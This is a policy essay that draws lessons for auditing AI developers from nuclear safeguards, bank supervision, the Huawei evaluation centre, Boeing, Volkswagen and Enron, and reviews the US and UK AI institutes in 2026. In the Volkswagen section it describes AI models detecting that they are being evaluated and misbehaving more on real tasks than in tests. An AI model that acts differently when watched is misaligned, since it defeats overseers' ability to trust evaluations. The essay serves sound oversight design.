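A state can also account for all the nuclear material it declares and still build a bomb with material it hides. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors hadn't entered because their routine visits covered only agreed points where Iraq had declared material.

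The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. About 140 states have it in force. Besides nuclear material, they must declare things such as uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, fuel research and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to look for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to clean away. A state may cover up equipment to protect trade secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there.

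Like Iraq, an AI developer could let inspectors examine the product it sells while keeping a more dangerous model they don't know about. So a developer should have to declare every large training run, every model in internal use, and every data center it owns or rents. Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. METR's first project at OpenAI covers one training run, which the two sides agreed on in advance. METR may find serious problems in that run, but the project can't rule out another worrying run.

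AI inspectors have no obvious equivalent of the cloth. A deleted model may leave traces in logs, electricity bills, staff messages and people's memories, but the company controls the records and can restrict access to the people.

### Could records of computing use replace plutonium?

Material accounting works for plutonium because if 8 kg leaves a plant, the plant has 8 kg less. A thief can copy a model's weights without changing the original, so an inventory of models would still balance after the theft. There is also no unit of dangerous capability that inspectors could add up.

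Computing power is the closest substitute. Chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a large data center is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, work out how many hours they were available, and ask the developer to account for those hours. The following example uses invented figures for a company with 100,000 chips over 90 days.

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
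| Available (100,000 × 24 × 90) | 216 |
| Declared training runs | 90 |
| Serving customers | 70 |
| Smaller experiments | 35 |
| Idle or broken | 15 |
| Unaccounted for | 6 |

The gap is under 3%, but if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 6 million chip-hours amount to about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is a substantial training run, though less than a tenth of the 10^26 in the Illinois audit law. The inspectors would face the same problem as at a large plutonium plant, where a small percentage error can hide an amount that matters.

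A bigger difficulty is checking how a developer labels its chip-hours. An inspector with the right instrument can tell plutonium from lead even if the container is mislabelled. But a chip-hour spent training a secret model uses roughly as much electricity as one spent answering customers, so a dishonest developer could move six million hours from one category to the other without changing the totals. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the labels. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were holding. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. This would require changes to chips or their software, and secure places to repeat the training, so inspectors couldn't use it right away.

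The amount of computing power that matters also changes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The quantity of plutonium in a bomb, by comparison, has changed little in decades. A threshold that catches every worrying model today may miss some in two years. Fine-tuning a finished model to remove its refusals also takes so little computing power that a measure of total use would not reveal it.

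Computing records therefore seem useful mainly for finding large undeclared training runs. Inspectors could also use them to decide where to look next, for example by visiting a developer that can't explain a month of heavy use at one data center. The records give almost no evidence about whether a declared model is safe.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

American nuclear plants have government inspectors who work on site for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, began posting its own employees at them in the late 1970s and usually has two at each site. The plant must give them free office space. Federal rules also entitle them to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei and Altman used nearly the same phrase, but a nuclear plant can't withdraw the access. The plant's staff may not warn each other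 that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

An inspector who spends every day with a company's staff may start to see things their way. The NRC has long limited a resident inspector's stay at one plant, typically to seven years, and it restricts social contact with the plant's staff. Its managers visit to judge whether a resident is still objective.

Even a resident inspector who stays objective can miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimeter thick. The NRC had residents at the plant while this was happening. Acid deposits had been visible for years, and NRC staff had seen some of the evidence without recognizing how serious it was.

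The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also long stationed examiners at the largest ones, and it normally replaces the examiner in charge after five years. A 2004 law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. Banks pay for their supervision, but the regulator sets the fee, so a bank can't cut its payment over a finding it dislikes.

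These rules don't always prevent examiners from growing too close to the banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues deferred too much to the banks, and one said they saw this within three weeks of starting the job. If that account is typical, deference can begin long before a five-year limit applies. Frequent visits from a supervisor who has no relationship with the bank may help more.

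Inspectors at AI companies could easily be given the right to walk around unannounced and be employed by a public body. Rotating them between companies would be harder, because there are few specialists in testing the most capable models and only a handful of companies to rotate them among. Inspectors who rotate could also carry trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed preventing this by barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. A waiting period between assignments would also help prevent leaks, but inspectors would have to be paid while they wait, which governments can do more easily than nonprofits.

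The number of resident inspectors also has to suit the organization they inspect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. His firm sells security services, but his point is sound. Two residents can learn a nuclear plant well because it changes slowly, but six evaluators at an AI developer have to keep up with new models every few months, and many of the documents they read will soon be out of date.

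### Silicon Valley Bank: problems found and not fixed

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review of its own conduct that April that its supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. But when it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

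In late 2021, supervisors told the bank that its planning for a sudden loss of deposits had serious weaknesses. In the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began drafting an agreement to make the bank improve. They were still drafting it seven months later when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank's own models had shown that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, and managers had responded by changing the models' assumptions.

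The review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Some staff described pressure to collect more evidence before acting, and the review partly blamed a policy shift toward lighter supervision. The bank failed even though its supervisors had legal powers and inside information and had correctly diagnosed several of its faults. They had no deadline after which the bank would face consequences for doing nothing.

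This lesson applies to AI, where evaluators have fewer powers than those supervisors had. METR can tell Anthropic that it has probably crossed a threshold, but it can't set a deadline for the company to respond. A public verifier could have a rule that sends a serious finding to a minister or a regulator if it is still unresolved after, say, 60 days, and stops the developer from deploying the model more widely until someone signs a decision. Making the referral automatic matters more than the exact deadline, because no individual examiner then has to decide whether to confront the host company. The risk is that examiners will avoid calling a finding serious if they know it could trigger this process.

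METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish. Bank examination reports are confidential, partly because bad news can start a run, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors didn't know about the 31 findings. A run weakens the bank itself, but a critical report on an AI model won't make the model more dangerous unless it explains how to misuse it, though the developer may lose customers. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker in AI, and evaluators can use publication to apply some of the pressure they have no legal power to apply.

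### The Huawei center

After British telecoms operators bought equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, the British government worried that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, who were British specialists with high-level security clearances and could examine Huawei's source code.

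In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticized the arrangement because Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, a say in choosing the center's senior staff, and set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, came to chair the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government and the telecoms operators. Each year outside auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the center's work, and the board published a report.

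Those reports grew more critical. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control, and in 2019 it reported no material progress. In one product the center found 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. British officials attributed the defects to bad engineering rather than to the Chinese state, but attackers can exploit accidental flaws just as well.

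The center also had trouble showing that the code it had inspected was the code in the network. Operators install machine instructions on phone masts, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. If the center compiled the inspected source code and got the same instructions, byte for byte, it would know that the two matched. But Huawei's process for building its software was so complicated and inconsistent that repeating it gave different results. Some differences were harmless, such as a date stamp, but the inspectors couldn't easily rule out that others came from different source code. Years after the center opened, the board still couldn't give full assurance that British networks were running the inspected code. Matching a tested AI model to the deployed one poses the same problem, though a fixed file of weights is easier to compare than the output of a process like Huawei's.

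Reading the code helped the inspectors more than reading a model's weights would help an AI evaluator, because a skilled person can find the faulty line in source code, but nobody can yet reliably find a fault in billions of numbers. Rebuilding a model from its training data and code to confirm that they produced it could also cost as much as the original training, and the result might still differ slightly.

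Britain's way of organizing the center would transfer better. Huawei paid for the inspectors but could not choose the chair of the board that judged their work, and the board published unwelcome findings about the company for years. An AI developer could fund a similar center on its own premises, with security-cleared staff who could see the most sensitive material and a board led by UK AISI or its American counterpart. It would be safer for the public body to employ the staff as well, so that their careers don't depend on the developer. The telecom operators' seats on the board could go to the developer's large customers, such as hospitals and banks, which have their own reasons to want an honest report.

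What happened to Huawei depended on American sanctions as well as the findings. In January 2020 the government restricted Huawei's share of the new 5G networks. In July it ordered operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, because new sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it had been using and the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could manage the risk of the replacements. Huawei had put up with ten years of inspection because it wanted to sell to British operators and the government could restrict those sales. American developers don't need UK AISI's approval to sell their models in Britain, so they have much less reason to accept a center like the one in Banbury.

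## How have verification regimes failed in aviation, car emissions and accounting?

Boeing, Volkswagen and Enron needed outside approval, as Huawei did in Britain. Regulators had to certify Boeing's planes and Volkswagen's cars, and an auditor had to sign Enron's accounts. All three got approval for something seriously defective, and official inquiries later identified where the checks had failed.

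### Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the 737 MAX project, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

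Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and pushed the nose down without the pilot's input. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The FAA unit that decides what pilots must learn didn't know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines up to $1 million off each plane if pilots needed time in a simulator, which gave it a commercial reason to keep training short. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA unit. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

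Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result but didn't report it. Undue pressure may be one reason. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

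The faults became public only after two crashes. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both times, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Between the crashes, the FAA had estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded them only after China and the European Union had done so.

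An 18-month congressional inquiry blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the inquiry's report. Earlier that year, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded that the delegation system was effective. Both could be partly right, because delegation may work well for familiar parts but badly for a new system that becomes more powerful after its first safety assessment.

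In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA can't delegate its decision on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.

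The results are mixed so far. In February 2024, a legally required expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganization had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because the plane had left Boeing's factory without four bolts. The accident shows that the FAA's supervision of Boeing still had serious gaps, but it is poor evidence about the new certification rules because the fault was in how Boeing built that plane.

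For AI, the case suggests that a public body can let developers run many tests but should make the most important technical judgments itself. A developer's staff usually choose the tests, run them and decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. UK AISI was able to form its own view of OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra because it had built a difficult test and employed people who could interpret the result.

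The public body should also examine the assumptions behind a claim. Boeing guessed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and a claim that a safeguard is adequate often depends on a similar guess about how long an attacker will keep trying. Whenever a developer makes a system more powerful after the first assessment, it should have to report the change to everyone who relied on that assessment.

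Employing experts isn't enough if managers ignore them. FAA specialists objected to how Boeing had protected the 737 MAX's rudder cables, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. A public verifier could require managers to give written reasons when they overrule a technical finding, and let the specialists attach their objections.

### Volkswagen

Before 2015, a carmaker could choose which EU country would approve a new model, and it paid the laboratory that tested it. In the United States, regulators relied heavily on the manufacturers' own test results. In both places, the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

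Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests from signals such as speed, running time, air pressure and steering wheel position. During a test, it fully controlled emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, it relaxed those controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, uncovered the gap by paying West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The researchers, who weren't looking for cheating, put portable instruments in the cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in a California state laboratory. The researchers published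 their results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers.

The independent researchers who found the discrepancy also had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and offered a recall that was supposed to fix them. California's regulator then repeated one part of the laboratory test several times, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, only after regulators used their power to block sales by refusing to approve its 2016 models.

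European authorities had less excuse for missing the problem, because the European Commission's own scientists had published road measurements since 2011 showing that diesel cars emitted far more than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry later criticized the Commission and national governments for failing to act. Manufacturers could have met the emissions limits with widely available technology, so the gap between road and laboratory results was due more to their economic choices than to an engineering problem.

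Since September 2017, the EU has required new models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU later lowered this ratio. According to the European Court of Auditors, all member states must now check cars in real driving, and third parties may test them too. Since 2020, each country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and the Commission has been able to run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

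The auditors welcomed these changes in 2019 but warned that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests, that high costs could limit third-party testing, and that much depended on national governments (EU Reporter, 2019). *EU air quality rules are failing*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, was more critical, claiming that some new cars that passed the road test still emitted dangerous amounts of pollution. This is possible because the road test covers only a limited range of conditions, such as temperature and acceleration, and a car can pollute more outside that range.

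Even so, road testing seems to have worked for nitrogen oxides. Later roadside measurements showed that diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted much less than older ones. By contrast, manufacturers still prove compliance with carbon dioxide limits in the laboratory. EU auditors later found no meaningful fall over a decade in real-world carbon dioxide emissions from conventional cars, according to Fuels & Lubes' *Europe falling short on curbing car emissions, auditors warn*. Data from cars' fuel meters showed that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel on the road than in the test. Heavier cars explain some of the lack of progress, but not the gap between the test and the road, since both figures are for the same cars.

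This case shows that verifiers should test products under conditions the products can't recognize as a test. That is harder with AI, because a model can infer from any detail of a task that it is being evaluated. Verifiers can do as California did and change a familiar test in ways that shouldn't affect a well-behaved model. If the results change sharply, something other than the model's ability or values is affecting them.

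A verifier could also check a random sample of what a model does for real users, with personal details removed, and publish the ratio of real-world to test misbehavior, like the ratio for cars. In the earlier invented example, a model misbehaved in 2% of real tasks but only 0.4% of tests, which gives a ratio of 5. A sample of 5,000 real tasks would contain about 100 cases of misbehavior, enough to show that the test figure was far too low. Detecting behavior that occurs once in a million tasks would require a much larger sample.

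This method suits claims about how AI agents behave at work. It is much less useful for claims about weapons, because few users ask for help with them and those who succeed try to hide it. The method also requires access to the records. Anthropic's terms with METR exclude customer data, so METR could at most use it to check the company's own use of its models.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Public companies in the United States must publish accounts, and an outside auditor must state whether those accounts follow the accounting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, relied heavily on these auditors. In 2000, Enron, a large energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, slightly over half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

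Enron used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had doubts. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay. The next month, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

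Journalists began to question Enron's profits in spring 2001, and an employee warned its chairman in August. In the fall, Enron announced large losses, the SEC opened an inquiry, and the company corrected several years of accounts before filing for bankruptcy in December. An investigation by Enron's board criticized Andersen for poor oversight and for advising on some of the accounting it had to check, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen (2002) admitted one error of judgment but said it had not received critical information. Enron did mislead Andersen, but that doesn't explain why Andersen sidelined a specialist who was asking the right questions.

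The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* found "systemic and catastrophic failure" among both public and private watchdogs. Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and gave the choice of auditor to independent board members instead of executives. It also required audit firms to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years. But it left companies paying their own auditors.

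The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors. It is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC must approve its rules and budget, as Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, three auditor suits test the PCAOB's enforcement powers* explains. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish the inspectors by withholding payment.

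### What do the PCAOB's inspections show?

Each year the PCAOB inspects a sample of audits at the largest firms. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
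|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These failure rates don't represent all audits. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of 64 audits because they looked risky and only 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among the risky ones. The 12 random audits were clean, but they are too few to show much, since a firm with faults in 22% of its audits would still have about a 5% chance of 12 clean ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files and not the company's books.

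George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest improvement is real. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four to between 14% and 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the fall to 8%. He suspects the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

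Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better audits, because the inspector has changed at the same time as the results. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so a low figure has a precedent. And the PCAOB still reports many faults elsewhere, including in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

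In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair is a retired EY auditor, and EY's rate fell the most among the Big Four. Kramer doesn't claim that the chair took part in EY's case, but wants confirmation that the chair did not.

Disciplinary actions by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Accounting Today, *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh,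 *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

The PCAOB's legal position is also weak. The Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from dismissal in 2010, so the SEC can remove them without proving misconduct. An accountant is now challenging how the PCAOB gets its money, appoints its officers and judges cases. An appeals court ruled against him in June 2026, but only on whether he could sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge to PCAOB* (2026). *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants in Southeast Asia filed another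 suit in November over demands that they travel to Washington.

Enron's collapse suggests that a verifier's income should not depend on what it finds, and that this rule should cover individual teams as well as whole firms. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have lost the client with little trouble, but the partner in charge and his Houston office depended on Enron. An AI evaluator should therefore have to show how much each team and its managers depend on a developer, as well as the developer's share of the whole organization's revenue. For the same reason, Accenture's size offers less protection in its work at Anthropic than it seems to.

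Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on consulting would be fairly easy to copy. A company that helps a developer build or sell its models shouldn't also verify claims about them. The rule would also have to cover access, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic but needs its permission to continue. The PCAOB has a legal right to inspect audit firms, so it doesn't need their permission, but it does depend on the officials who approve its budget.

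### Do these comparisons work for AI?

Regulators in these sectors had clearer things to check than an AI inspector would. European law limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, which a laboratory could test. Accountants had detailed rules, and plane crashes were obvious. There is no agreed unit or limit for how well an AI model resists misuse, and a model that helps a criminal may leave no sign that it did. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as "nascent". Someone could reasonably object that an AI inspector would have no standard to inspect against, and that a system borrowed from these sectors would issue official approvals based on little evidence.

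The objection is correct about much of AI but overstates how well standards worked in the other sectors. At first it wasn't clear how far Enron had broken the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether the accounting standards allowed companies to play "numbers games". Boeing's four-second assumption was consistent with FAA guidance. These companies caused disasters despite agreed standards, and partly because a standard was wrong or easy to satisfy on paper.

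Standards also often come after measurement. When the West Virginia researchers drove their three cars, no law limited what a car could emit on the road. They helped show that such a limit was needed, and the EU had one about three years later. AI institutes can also help show where standards are needed by publishing results from tests that aren't yet standards, provided they don't present the results as certificates of safety.

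Many of developers' claims can be checked without a new standard. An inspector can establish whether a company tested the version it sold, reported all the tests it ran, or told the government about an incident on time. Some of the most important facts in the 737 MAX case were of this kind. Boeing could have told the right people at the FAA that MCAS had become more powerful, and the FAA needed no new theory of aviation safety to learn this.

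The objection is much stronger against broad claims, such as that a model poses little risk of catastrophe. The FAA could estimate 15 future crashes because it had accident records, a known fleet and a fault it could describe. Nobody has comparable records for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and waiting to collect them would be unacceptable. A verifier that passed such a model would be claiming knowledge it didn't have. It would do better to report what it tried, for how long, and what it couldn't examine, and leave elected officials to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

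## What keeps a public verifier competent and independent?

A public verifier needs skilled staff, the money to keep them, and superiors who let it publish what it finds. In 2026 Britain's institute was better off in all three respects than its American counterpart, CAISSI (called CAISI until October).

### Budgets, staff and legal standing

Press reports in the summer of 2026 put CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year, a third of it borrowed. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center had received the same amount in each of the previous two years. Transformer reports that the rest comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology.

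UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $89 million at an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound. That is 5.9 times the American budget of $15 million, consistent with Transformer's "almost six times". *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published by the Associated Press in November, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British budget, evidently because it leaves out the loan.

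| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (January 2026) | Up to $10 million from Congress (fiscal 2026), plus about $5 million from the loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (January 2026) | Roughly 30 in total (August 2026) |
| Founding law | None | None |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (since July 2026) | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to a White House office (November 2026) |
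| Leadership | Interim director from September 2025 | Head of NIST as acting director (November 2026) |
| Publication | Many test results, most recently in December 2026 | No model assessments, on White House orders (since June 2026) |

Most of the cost of a hard test is the staff time needed to build it. UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, but a typical run cost only a few hundred dollars. A center with 30 people can't easily spare several of them for that long. The American center has too few experts, although Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington.

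No law protects either institute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized the American center, so the executive branch can rename, move or close it. The British government has similar freedom and has already used it.

### The American center in 2026

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days. A Commerce official, however, told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department "decided to move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

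The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but gave no reason for dropping Burns. Some officials suspected the reason was the administration's dispute with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Burns lost the job within days, though nobody publicly questioned his ability.

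In May, the White House told the center to delete its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gold reports that officials told the center the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was about to sign.

In June, days after Trump signed that order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The center kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why the center had to stop publishing for agencies to carry out the order. According to Gold, the center also had to stay out of meetings between agencies.

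By then it was hard to tell who was in charge of AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. In November, two members of Congress proposed the American AI Security Act. The bill would make developers give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

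Fall resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent director since. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead. Its members are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the leaders he named is from the testing center.

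About a week later, reporters learned of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports the administration's explanation that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions. It also cites a Commerce official who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the center.

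In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement or a looser version of it. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Much of this account comes from unnamed people, some of whom were on the losing side. None of them describes an official changing a test result. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but so far there is public evidence only of muting. Muting is still serious, because outsiders can't notice an altered result if a center publishes nothing.

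### Dependence on the companies

Both institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so a developer that resents a report can simply supply the next model late.

The institutes also recruit from the companies they test, since few people have worked on the most capable models anywhere else. Paul Christiano, who led the American center's safety work, used to run a team at OpenAI. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. People also leave the institutes for the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, the year after the institute signed its agreement with the company. Nothing suggests she treated Anthropic leniently, but a suspicious rival couldn't easily rule it out.

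The pay gap encourages such moves. Kratsios told a House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more at a private company, and that the center should recruit them for "tours of duty". Short postings bring in people with current knowledge who might never accept a career on government pay. But most of these testers will soon be looking for another job, often at a company whose model they have just tested.

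Former employees may also own shares in a developer. In a hypothetical case, a tester with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000, a large part of a government salary, if a bad report lowered the share price by 5%. American law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their finances, unless they get a waiver. It does much less to stop officials from being swayed by the hope of a future job, because an official who hasn't started looking for one has nothing to declare.

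There is little direct evidence on whether these ties affect findings about AI, and research on other government agencies gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, been tougher in enforcement cases, perhaps because tough lawyers impress employers. A tester may likewise get a better job offer by finding a serious flaw than by missing it. The risk of bias is greater in deciding whether to publish the flaw, because publication helps the tester's reputation but embarrasses the company that might hire them.

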